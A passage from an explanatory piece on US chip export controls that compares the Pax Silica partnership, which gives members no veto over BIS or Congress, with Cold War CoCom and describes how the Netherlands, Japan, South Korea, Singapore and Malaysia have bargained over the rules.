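Membership gives partners a place to raise complaints but little control over American rules. Singapore signed but is still on the list of countries that need licences. The EU also signed, but its trade commissioner had to object publicly to the MATCH Act. South Korea is another signatory, and its companies need American approval each year for their factories in China.

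During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated controls on exports to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. Its members had to agree unanimously on which goods to control, so any member could block a proposal. That made the controls slower to change and sometimes weaker, but the members had agreed to them. Pax Silica gives its members no similar veto over BIS or Congress.

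Partners have had more influence when they bargained directly. The Netherlands and Japan won their exemption in December 2024 by adopting controls of their own, and South Korea has kept its factories in China supplied because the world needs the memory chips they make. Singapore and Malaysia have less to bargain with, since Nvidia can sell its scarce chips elsewhere. Like any company, they can submit comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027.
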